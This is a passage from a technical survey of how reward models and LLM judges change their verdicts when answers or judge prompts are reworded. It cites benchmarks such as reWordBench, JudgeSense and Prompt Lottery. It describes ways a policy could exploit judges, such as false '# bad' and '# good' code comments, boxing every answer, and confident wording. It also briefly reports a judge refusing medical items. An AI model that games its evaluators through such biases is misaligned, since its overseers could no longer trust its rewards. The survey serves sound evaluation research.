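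The benchmark applies 28 transformations, each to the prompts it suits. Some use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or encoding the question in a simple cipher. Others imitate everyday variation, including paraphrases, typing errors and machine-transcribed speech. The rest target code, mathematics or safety. A model passes on a pair if it still ranks the better response higher.

All ten models lost accuracy on many of the transformations, and their ranking changed. Of the seven scoring models, the one that was most accurate on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. A developer who chose a reward model by its RewardBench rank could easily have chosen a different one if the same test had been presented in another form.

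The overall drops, however, combine paraphrases with much harsher changes. The table separates the two for seven of the ten models and gives the accuracy loss in percentage points. A negative figure means accuracy rose.

| Model | Paraphrase | Back-translation | Inserted letters | Question in cipher | Misleading code comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM Llama 3B | 14 | 15 | 6 | 26 | 86 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 16 | 15 | 3 | 25 | 71 |
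| URM Llama 8B | 11 | 12 | 1 | 22 | 71 |
| QRM Llama 8B | 10 | 5 | −5 | 5 | 52 |
| InternLM2 20B | 8 | 14 | 8 | 25 | 40 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 15 | 13 | 18 | 19 | 41 |
| Skywork Critic 70B | 10 | 13 | 2 | 9 | 57 |

For the last column, Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one, and the smallest model's accuracy fell from 96 to 10 percent. The comments are false, so this is closer to an attack and does not test paraphrase. The cipher tests whether a model can decode the question.

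These seven models started at 75 to 92 percent accuracy, and paraphrasing alone lowered it by 8 to 16 points, so at least 8 to 16 percent of their rankings must have flipped. For most of the models, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more than inserting a stray letter into 30 percent of the words did, perhaps because a misspelt answer keeps its original vocabulary and sentence structure.

Some of the loss in accuracy may come from changes in meaning. Wu and colleagues had Llama 3 70B reword the question and both answers, and they checked the results only on a small scale. If Llama made mistakes as often as GPT-4.1 did in Razin and colleagues' check (2.25 percent of texts), about 6.6 percent of items would contain at least one bad paraphrase. Not all of those would reverse the ranking, so errors at that rate would not explain the whole loss. Rewording also gives both answers the same model's style.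 If a reward model had picked the better answer partly by its style, its accuracy would fall, and that drop would be a fair measure of how much it had relied on style.

Adding a meaningless string such as "and true is true" to the prompt and answers raised QRM's accuracy from 71 to 83 percent, so the addition changed at least 12 percent of its rankings.

The clearest case of a model relying on presentation comes from RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the correct solution always has its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always has it under an "# Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, the accuracy of Skywork's Llama 8B model fell from above 95 percent to 73 percent. Scores generally fell for the correct solutions and rose for the wrong ones.

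InternLM2 gained a point after the swap, and the eight other models lost between 2 and 19 points. Skywork's model was still right on nearly three quarters of the swapped pairs, so it was not judging by the box alone.

The swap exposes the preference because it changes the two answers in opposite directions, so the bonus for the box does not cancel out. A policy could easily earn that bonus by boxing every final answer, correct or not.

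Not every test finds such losses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models respect the preferences of particular users. It reports that the models' preferences persisted after Qwen2.5 32B reworded every response. The two responses in each pair differ in content, because the rejected one fails to meet the user's stated preferences. This result fits the simple model in which wording decides the ranking only when the difference in content is small.

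### Why implicit reward models are more exposed

The seven scoring models in reWordBench are explicit reward models, the usual kind with an added scoring layer. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score for an answer comes from how much more likely the language model is to write that answer than it was before training on preferences:

explicit: r(x, a) = u · h(x, a)

implicit: r(x, a) = β log( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) )

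Here h is the internal state after the model has read the question and answer, u is a list of learned weights, π is the trained language model, π₀ is the model before training, and β is a fixed scale. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Any language model trained this way is also an implicit reward model.

Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on a preferred and a rejected answer changes the score of a third answer, holding the model's internal states fixed for simplicity. In an explicit reward model, the third answer's score rises if its internal state is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected answer's. These states tend to reflect meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred answer usually rises too.

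In an implicit model, the effect also depends on the exact tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so making one word more likely makes others less likely, including its synonyms. For a token v in the new answer and a token w in the preferred one, the direction of the effect depends on

ρ = [1 if v = w, otherwise 0] − π(v) − π(w) + Σ π(t)²

This simplified version applies when both answers have the same next-token probabilities at that point, and the sum runs over all tokens t. In an invented example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and one other word 0.1, and the preferred answer used "yes". The sum of squares is 0.42. For "yes", ρ = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, so training raises its score. For "certainly", ρ = −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48, so the same step lowers the score of an answer with the same meaning.

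In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. The preferred answers used phrases such as "In my view, the answer is yes", which the researchers then replaced with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly". Both kinds of model ranked all the original answers correctly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the implicit models were systematically preferring the wrong answer.

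The contrast is much weaker on real chat data. The same researchers trained each of six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as both kinds of reward model.

| Test answers | Explicit accuracy (%) | Implicit accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Translated into French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Translated into Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount for both types of model, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones. But guessing scores 50 percent, and the implicit models started closer to that, so they lost nearly half of their lead over guessing, while the explicit models lost about a quarter. Translation changes nearly every word, yet it reduced the explicit models' accuracy more than the implicit models'. The mechanism explains how an implicit model can fail on synonyms,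 but the chat results do not show that it always loses more accuracy when the wording changes. The stronger practical reason to prefer an explicit model in this setting is that it was more accurate both before and after paraphrasing.

That advantage does not hold for every kind of change. When Razin and colleagues tested the chat-trained models on mathematics and code, the implicit models averaged 72 percent and the explicit ones 62 percent, a difference that a test using only paraphrases would miss.

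### What the Judge Reliability Harness found

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software from the RAND Corporation for testing LLM judges. The software generates reworded answers, lets people review them, and runs a judge on them. The researchers tried it with four judges on datasets including Persuade, HarmBench and FORTRESS. Judges score the student essays in Persuade from 1 to 6. They mainly give yes-or-no verdicts on HarmBench and FORTRESS, which cover harmful requests and threats to public safety.

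GPT-4o mini wrote the altered texts and Gemini 3 Pro checked them. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected score, averaged over the judges.

| Change to the text | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated text) | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Layout only (three kinds) | 35.0 to 52.5 | 50.0 to 61.7 | 72.5 to 82.5 |
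| Longer version | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Shorter version | 47.5 | not reported | 72.5 |
| Meaning reversed | not tested | 63.3 | 50.0 |

These percentages measure how often the judges gave the expected score, not how often their scores stayed the same after rewording. A judge that consistently gives an essay 4 when the expected score is 5 fails every time. The first row is therefore needed for comparison. On Persuade, the judges did worse on repeated texts than on paraphrases, so rewording can't explain the 40 percent of paraphrases they scored wrongly. On HarmBench, the two figures are close.

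FORTRESS is the only one of the three on which paraphrases did clearly worse than repeated text, by 26 points. Part of that gap could come from the paraphraser. Dev and colleagues report that safety guardrails limited GPT-4o when it edited other harmful material. If a paraphraser softens dangerous details, the correct verdict changes.

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes, such as extra blank lines or indentation, generally do more damage than paraphrasing. That holds on Persuade and HarmBench but not on FORTRESS. The results also differ by judge. In the table below, the first three columns are averages over all the tests, and the last two give the average error in essay scores, in points on the six-point scale.

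| Judge | Persuade (%) | HarmBench (%) | FORTRESS (%) | Essay error, repeated text | Essay error, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3 | 60.5 | 69.4 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 62.3 | 70.0 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.2 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.6 | 73.9 | 78.8 | 1.10 | 0.80 |

Claude and Gemini made larger errors on paraphrased essays than on repeated ones, and Gemini's error tripled. GPT-4o and Llama made smaller errors on the paraphrased essays.

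None of these rankings is reliable, because most tests used about ten texts. If a judge gets six of ten right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 26 to 88 percent. *Judge Reliability Harness* describes its experiments as preliminary in its conference abstract. The software is more useful than the scores, particularly because it includes repeated texts and texts with reversed meanings as well as paraphrases.

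### Judges that have the correct answer

Replacing fixed grading rules with an LLM judge can also make an evaluation less sensitive to wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompts for each. They graded the answers in two ways. One used fixed rules, such as counting the words an answer shares with the reference or taking the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. The other gave an LLM judge the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and asked whether the response matched.

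On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the rules ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models was also more consistent with the judge. The average rank correlation between prompts, where 1 means the same order every time, rose from 0.30 with the rules to 0.92 with the judge. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories and accepts free-form answers, it rose from 0.59 to 0.87.

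Human graders largely agreed with the judge on samples of the answers. For 73 percent of the sampled questions, they marked the answers from the 12 prompts either all right or all wrong. Much of the instability under the rules therefore came from the grading.

Careful rules can do as well as a judge. On the MATH benchmark, software that recognises equivalent expressions gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge.

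This result is good evidence that a judge can recognise the same answer in different words when it has the correct answer to compare. Judging the quality of an open-ended answer is much harder. A judge that reliably matches "the sea" to "the ocean" may still give a higher quality score to the more elegant of two equivalent essays. For training, the result supports using judges with reference answers wherever such answers exist, but it doesn't test whether a policy could find wordings that such a judge wrongly accepts.

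### Edits that should change the score

An evaluator that gives every answer a 7 is useless, yet it has perfect self-agreement, a flip rate of zero and no score shift. Because it ties on every pair, its ranking accuracy is 50 percent both before and after paraphrasing, so its accuracy loss is also zero.

A judge can be stable because it is biased. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would never change its choice when the answers were reworded. Norman and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges at temperature 0 and showed them each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most consistent on repeated runs, with a reliability of at least 0.95, but they favoured one position in about 69 and 63 percent of comparisons, respectively.

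The remedy is to give each answer a second altered version, a*, that changes the content and makes the answer worse. An edit might replace the correct number, add a "not", or turn "may cause" into "causes". It should alter as few words as possible. The paraphrase then changes many words and no content, while the edit changes few words and the content that matters, so an evaluator that responds mainly to surface similarity will do badly on the comparison. Two further measures follow:

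detection rate = share of answers for which r(x, a) > r(x, a*)

separation = mean of [ r(x, a) − r(x, a*) ] / mean of | r(x, a) − r(x, a′) |

The separation is the drop in score when an answer becomes wrong, divided by the shift in score under paraphrase. Suppose one evaluator's scores shift by 0.1 under paraphrase and fall by 0.1 when an answer becomes wrong, while another's shift by 0.4 and fall by 2.0. Their separations are 1 and 5, so the second evaluator is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though paraphrasing moves its scores four times as much. In training, that larger shift could still reward rewording when all the policy's answers are equally correct, so the tester should report the paraphrase shift as well as the separation.

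On FORTRESS, the judges tested by Dev and colleagues matched the expected verdict on 83 percent of repeated texts but only 50 percent of texts with the meaning reversed, where the worst judge scored 30 percent. Either the judges often missed the change, or the edits often did not reverse the correct verdict. These edits need human review as much as paraphrases do. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts that a model had edited to break the rules.

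On the corrected transcripts, the two judges had opposite weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 that broke the rules and correctly passed 15 of the 16 edited to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 and passed 12. Averaged over both kinds of edit, both judges would score 81 percent. If used as a source of reward, Claude would let more violations through, while Gemini would penalise more acceptable behaviour.

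Agreement with the correct labels needs an allowance for chance. Cohen's kappa makes one:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If 90 percent of the answers in a test are acceptable, a judge that passes everything agrees with the labels 90 percent of the time and has a kappa of 0. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct labels, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 67 percent of items, with a kappa of only 0.31.

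## Testing whether verdicts change when the judge's instructions are reworded

An LLM judge's verdict also depends on its instructions, and whoever runs the evaluation usually writes only one version of them. To test how much the wording matters, a tester keeps the question and answer fixed, rewords the instructions and checks whether the verdict changes. This test doesn't measure whether rewording the answer changes the verdict. A judge that adds 0.4 points to every formal answer, whatever its instructions, would pass, and a policy could still exploit the bonus.

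Yagubyan tested two equivalent prompts on ten questions, with 20 trials each, and the majority verdict changed on several questions. Yagubyan concludes that "the judge" is the model and its prompt together. A reliability figure measured under one prompt may therefore not hold under another.

### Measuring agreement between two wordings

The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict under two equivalent instructions. JudgeSense, the benchmark that introduced it, subtracts the judge's self-agreement on an unchanged instruction:

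ΔJSS = agreement across two wordings − agreement on one wording repeated

ΔJSS is the excess flip rate with the sign reversed, so a ΔJSS of −0.05 means that rewording lowers agreement by five percentage points more than noise alone does.

When one verdict is much more common than the other, a judge will often give the same verdict under both wordings by chance, so the measure of agreement should account for this. Cohen's kappa can do so by treating the two wordings as two raters.

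| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass under both wordings | 45 | 85 |
| Fail under both wordings | 45 | 5 |
| Pass under the first wording only | 5 | 5 |
| Pass under the second wording only | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement (pₒ) | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance (pₑ) | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Judge B passes 90 percent of answers under either wording, so its verdicts under the two wordings would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if they were unrelated. Of the ten answers it fails under the first wording, it passes five under the second, so half of those rejections depend on how the prompt is worded.

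Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a rating scale, and Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters or wordings. None of these measures shows whether the verdicts are right. In an early version of JudgeSense, the correct answer always came first in each pair, and most judges got a perfect JSS only because of that layout. The current version shows each pair in both orders.

### What JudgeSense found in 25 judges

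The current version of JudgeSense tests 25 judges, nearly all at temperature 0, on 880 items with human labels. Each task has five instruction templates, and each item appears under two of them. One coherence template begins "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)", and another begins "How coherent is the following text?"

| Task | Items | Possible verdicts | Mean ΔJSS |
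|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a text's coherence | 250 | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Check whether a statement is factually correct | 250 | Yes, No | −0.057 |
| Choose the better response | 130 | A, B | −0.045 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 250 | A, B | −0.034 |

The researchers treated a loss of less than 0.02 as too small to matter, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. Seven of the 25 judges are Qwen models from one company and probably behave similarly, so the researchers didn't count them as seven independent pieces of evidence in the main analysis. In that analysis, the losses for coherence and factual correctness are clearly above the threshold, but the other two losses could be below it.

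Most of the difference between coherence and the other tasks comes from coherence's five-point scale, which gives the judge more ratings to switch between. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. Most of the ratings that changed moved by a single point. This doesn't make yes-or-no judges safer, because their confidence can change without changing the verdict, and a finer scale would show that change.

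The choice of judge mattered about as much as the choice of task. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062 and Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332. Qwen3 judges did not become steadily more stable on any task as their size increased from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters.

#### When noise hides sensitivity

Subtracting self-agreement stops noise from counting as sensitivity, but it can also make a noisy judge look stable, as happens clearly in one of the coherence results.

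| Judge | Agreement across wordings | Agreement on repeats | ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.616 | 0.670 | −0.054 |

DeepSeek looks nearly four times as stable when measured by ΔJSS, but its verdicts agree across wordings much less often. A noisy judge's probabilities are less extreme, so rewording tends to change them less, and the excess flip rate scales with the square of that change.

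JudgeSense therefore sets aside the 11 of 98 results where self-agreement is below 0.90. A tester should report both agreement rates, not only the difference, and measure them in the software that will run the judge. When the researchers ran Haiku through an agent program that sent it 50 items at a time, its self-agreement on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and its apparent sensitivity shrank to 0.124.

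#### Inverted answers and other false alarms

In an earlier version of JudgeSense, one factuality template had judges say whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant it was accurate, while in the other templates "yes" meant it was accurate. The benchmark therefore recorded a disagreement when a judge answered both versions correctly. The apparent flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, which pointed to a fault in the template. The current templates are all worded in the same direction. A tester who wants to include inverted questions has to convert the answers to a common meaning before comparing them.

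Refusals and unreadable answers can cause similar confusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the calls on the relevance task, which uses medical passages, while Haiku refused none. Of the calls Sonnet did not refuse, 22 percent gave no readable verdict, and this happened 2.7 times as often with one wording as with the other. Sonnet's low agreement on this task is therefore poor evidence about its judgment, though an automated pipeline would still need a rule for scoring the missing verdicts.

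The researchers assume that the templates in each pair are equivalent, but no independent raters checked the 40 pairs for the current release. The templates are short and the researchers print all of them, so readers can check. "Factually correct" and "accurate" are so close in meaning that the difference seems unlikely to explain much of the loss.

### What Prompt Lottery found with five prompts per judge

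*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested longer prompts and more kinds of judging. It combined 33 dataset-criterion pairs with five models and five prompts, for 825 conditions. In each set of five prompts, one was the original and Claude 3 Opus wrote the other four. The temperature was close to 0.

Five runs with the prompt unchanged gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. The table compares each model only with itself across the five wordings.

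| What the judge rated | Mean kappa | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer is grounded in evidence | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Whether an answer is correct, given a reference | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Whether a reply is interesting | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Whether a reply is specific | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| How much of a reference answer it conveys | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
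| Whether a reply is understandable | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Overall quality, 1 to 10 (MT-Bench prompts) | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Whether a reply is good (yes or no) | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The average is 0.40, but the paper's text repeatedly describes a fall from 0.89 to 0.24, without explaining why the two figures differ. The most likely reason is that 0.24 pools verdicts from different models as well as different prompts, so it includes disagreement between models. The 0.40 figure is the better measure of the effect of rewording a given judge's prompt.

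Even 0.40 partly reflects changes in meaning between the prompts. The original MT-Bench prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. One of its supposed paraphrases asks about coherence and informativeness, and another about clarity and usefulness. A judge that followed these instructions closely should sometimes give different scores. Annotators rated the prompt pairs 76 out of 100 for equivalence on average, which leaves room for such differences. The correctness prompts are much closer to each other, yet Qwen3-VL's kappa on them was only 0.20, compared with 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B.

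#### How people compare

Ten freelance annotators rated 650 examples under the same kinds of reworded instructions, with at least three people per example. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.80. Because this includes disagreement between people, it should, if anything, understate how consistent one person would be. An earlier annotation study cited in the paper found that rewording the guidelines lowered human agreement from 0.81 to 0.72.

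The comparison is uncertain, partly because a different coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, gives 0.63 for the same human ratings. The researchers also normalised the human figures to a scale from 0 to 1 but don't explain how. Kappa normally runs from −1 to 1, so if they rescaled that whole range, 0.80 would correspond to an ordinary kappa of 0.60. The human figure would still be higher than the models' 0.40, but the gap would be half as large.

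#### Reversed rankings

The researchers had one judge model rank four systems under each of the five prompts to see whether the prompt could change which system wins. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they order half the pairs of systems differently.

| Task | Mean τ | Rank positions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (SQuAD v2) | 0.18 | 43.3% |
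| Summary quality (SummEval) | 0.64 | 40.0% |
| Persona dialogue (MT-Bench prompts) | 0.80 | 10.0% |
| Topical dialogue (G-Eval prompts) | 0.83 | 10.0% |
| Everyday dialogue (MT-Bench prompts) | 1.00 | 0% |

A τ of 0.18 means about 41 percent of system pairs changed order between two prompts. On SQuAD v2, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen 3.6 Plus anywhere from first to last.

These results show almost the opposite pattern to the kappas. Rankings were least stable on correctness, where judges agreed with themselves fairly well, and most stable on the MT-Bench prompts, where agreement was low. A plausible explanation is that the four systems differed more on dialogue than on SQuAD v2, where they were about equally accurate and a few changed verdicts could reorder them. A leaderboard's stability depends on the gaps between systems as well as on the judge, so a tester has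 to measure it on the systems being ranked.

#### Combining several prompts

Averaging the scores from all five prompts brought them closer to human scores. The table gives correlations on the three datasets with public human ratings. The plurality rule keeps a score only if more than half of the prompts produce it.

| Dataset | Original prompt alone | Average of five | Plurality of five |
|---|---|---|---|
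| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The plurality figures overstate the method's benefit because, on tasks with more than two possible scores, only 59 percent of cases reached a plurality, and those are presumably the easier ones. The average covers every case, so its gains of 0.05 to 0.12 are a fairer estimate. The researchers did not compare the method with five samples from a single prompt, so some of that gain may come from making five judgments instead of one.

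No single prompt would have achieved the same result. On each dataset, the best of the five prompts beat the original by at most 0.02, and the best prompt varied by dataset.

Using five prompts takes five times as many calls as using one. To skip the other prompts where possible, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the plurality. They report that this takes about two calls per case on average and recovers 86 percent of the decisions from full aggregation. But their calculation applies the classifier's success rate on stable cases (69 percent) to all cases. In tasks with more than two scores, the original prompt matched the plurality only 44 percent of the time. Using that share and the classifier's reported error rates, the average is about three calls, which saves 40 percent of calls instead of 60.

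### Judges that accept a claim and its negation

A judge that always answers "yes" has a perfect JSS, but it contradicts itself when asked a question and its opposite. Hwang, Lee and colleagues asked 14 judges whether an answer was truthful and, separately, whether it was not truthful (*When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, 2026). They did the same for toxicity, grammar and whether a response gave real help with a prohibited goal (a successful "jailbreak"). A consistent judge says "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, and a judge that guesses is inconsistent half the time.

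The table gives the percentage of inconsistent pairs for six of the judges. The last column is the share of "yes" answers across all questions, minus the 50 percent that a consistent judge would give.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Excess "yes" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | +2.2 |
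| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 22.6 | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | −18.2 |

Random variation between runs explains little of this inconsistency. GPT-5 mini was inconsistent on 5.7 percent of pairs on average, but when Hwang and colleagues ran the same prompt three times, its verdicts varied on only 0.8 percent of items.

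In one jailbreak case, the goal was a video game glorifying violence against civilians. GPT-5 judged that the response gave concrete guidance because it specified the format, graphics and weapons. When asked whether the same response avoided concrete guidance, GPT-5 also answered "yes", on the grounds that the description was generic.

The excess of "yes" answers is small for the larger models, but it shows that each model's contradictions mostly go one way. It equals half the difference between the share of pairs with two "yes" answers and the share with two "no" answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, this works out to roughly 6.6 percent of pairs with two "yes" answers and 1.8 percent with two "no" answers. For GPT-5, the shares are about 1.0 and 3.7 percent.

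The way a question is worded affects which errors a safety judge makes. A judge that leans towards "no" tends to pass harmful responses when asked whether a response gave harmful guidance, and to penalise harmless ones when asked whether the response avoided harmful guidance. Developers can run both questions on a labelled sample to see which kind of error each produces.

Another test reverses the grading criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical questions, on the assumption that every verdict would reverse. Only 16.8 percent did for responses by Gemma, and 32.2 percent for responses by Llama. The judge may have largely ignored the criterion, in which case its stability under paraphrase would be worthless. But the small model Mistral 7B wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites. An answer that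 never mentions seeing a doctor fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor", so a careful judge would give the same verdict both times.

### Rewording a robot's goal

The same problem affects evaluators that score video. A robot's reward model may be a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. It estimates how much progress the robot made from a video of the robot and a description of the goal. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 checked paraphrases of their goals, about nine per recording.

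Simply rewording the goal could change the verdict on identical behaviour from failure to success. Verdicts were less stable when the paraphrase was further from the original, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably helped. Reward models trained on robot recordings were much more stable than general vision-language models, so the instability does not seem to come from a lack of general ability.

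One possible cause is that a general model treats the goal's description as evidence of what happened in the video. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked for rewards for "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a program that rewarded any change between consecutive frames, so any movement counted as progress. A goal phrased as an achievement may encourage this assumption more than one phrased as a command, although neither study isolates that effect.

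In robot learning, users may phrase a goal in many ways, so the wording can vary during training as well as testing. If the same movement earns 0.9 under "put the cup on the shelf" and 0.4 under "place the mug on the rack", the robot gets conflicting rewards. Training with only one phrasing avoids this conflict, but the rewards may still be consistently wrong.

### Effects on leaderboards

A leaderboard normally uses one prompt for every system, so a prompt that makes the judge stricter with all of them doesn't change the ranking. The ranking changes when a wording favours the kind of answer that one system tends to write.

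A judge's total score can stay nearly the same while many of its individual verdicts change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts under eight sets of instructions. Repeating the standard set at temperature 0 changed the outcome on 21.2 percent of prompts, but the total moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out. Another set asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. Under that set, the share of prompts with changed outcomes was 28.2 percentage points higher than repetition alone would explain, and the total fell by 4.09 points. This effect can't be attributed to paraphrase alone, because that set also changes what the judge has to do.

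A one-point lead on such a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one system is better. The operator could score every system under several equivalent prompts and publish the range of ranks. Anyone who uses individual verdicts, for example to find the questions a system fails, needs to know how often the verdict on each question stays the same across prompts, as well as the total score.

### Effects on training

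Training usually uses only one judge prompt, so verdict changes caused by its wording don't average out across prompts. In a typical arrangement, *ActReview* (2026) trains a model to write peer reviews, using a rubric that is prepared for each training example and then frozen. An LLM judge scores each requirement in the rubric from 1 to 5, and the weighted scores become the reward. *ActReview* also tests a single rubric shared by all examples. A quirk of wording in that shared rubric would affect every reward, while one in an example's own rubric would affect only that example.

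*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias. To include the instructions, the bias can be split in two:

score = true reward + s(P) + b(P, a) + noise

Here P is the judge's prompt and a is the answer. s(P) is how lenient the prompt makes the judge with every answer to a question, and b(P, a) is how much the prompt further changes the score of answer a. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which cancels s(P), so of these two terms only b(P, a) affects what the policy learns.

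Differences that look like random error across prompts can become a consistent bias when a developer uses only one prompt. Suppose one prompt adds 0.3 to the scores of long answers and an equivalent prompt adds 0.3 to the scores of short ones. A tester who alternates between them would see unstable verdicts but no average preference for either length. A policy trained on the first prompt alone would learn to write long answers because that prompt consistently rewards them.

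The most useful figure for training is therefore how often rewording the prompt changes the judge's ranking of answers to the same question. A judge that becomes one point harsher on everything may have a very poor JSS and still train a policy well. JudgeSense's preference task comes closest to measuring this, with a loss of 4.5 points. But its pairs are fairly clear-cut, since human annotators were unanimous on three quarters of them. When a policy's answers are more alike, as they often are late in training, the prompt's wording is more likely to determine which one gets the higher reward.

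## Which kinds of rewording raise scores

A flip rate measures how often scores change, but a policy can gain from a single style only if most of the changes go in the same direction. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had language models review rewritten versions of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. One pair of versions differed in how closely the English resembled a native speaker's, and another in how confident the writing sounded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave different scores to the native and non-native versions of 40 percent of papers, and to the confident and cautious versions of 46 percent.

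The two kinds of rewording had similar flip rates, but only confident wording raised the average score, by 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. The confident version scored higher on 40 percent of papers and the cautious version on 6 percent. The native-English version scored higher on 19 percent and the non-native version on 21 percent. An author would therefore gain on average by choosing confident wording over cautious wording, but not by choosing either kind of English.

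Whether a consistent preference is a fault still depends on whether the rewording kept the meaning and whether human readers share the preference.

### Confident and cautious wording

Macharla Vasu and colleagues drew 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of 21 subject areas. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reworded versions, with instructions to keep the original content, length and structure. The cautious versions contain more hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", and the confident ones contain more boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates". Six models then reviewed each version separately.

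| Reviewer | Confident version higher (% of papers) | Cautious version higher (% of papers) | Mean score, original | Mean score, confident | Mean score, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 9 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36 | 10 | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
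| GLM 4.7 | 55 | 19 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six reviewers scored the confident versions above the cautious ones. For Claude, the gap is smaller than the usual variation between two reviews of the same text (a standard deviation of about 0.5 points), so an author could easily miss it on one paper. Averaging over 504 papers reduces that variation to about 0.03 points. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21 percent of papers, and did the reverse for 3 percent.

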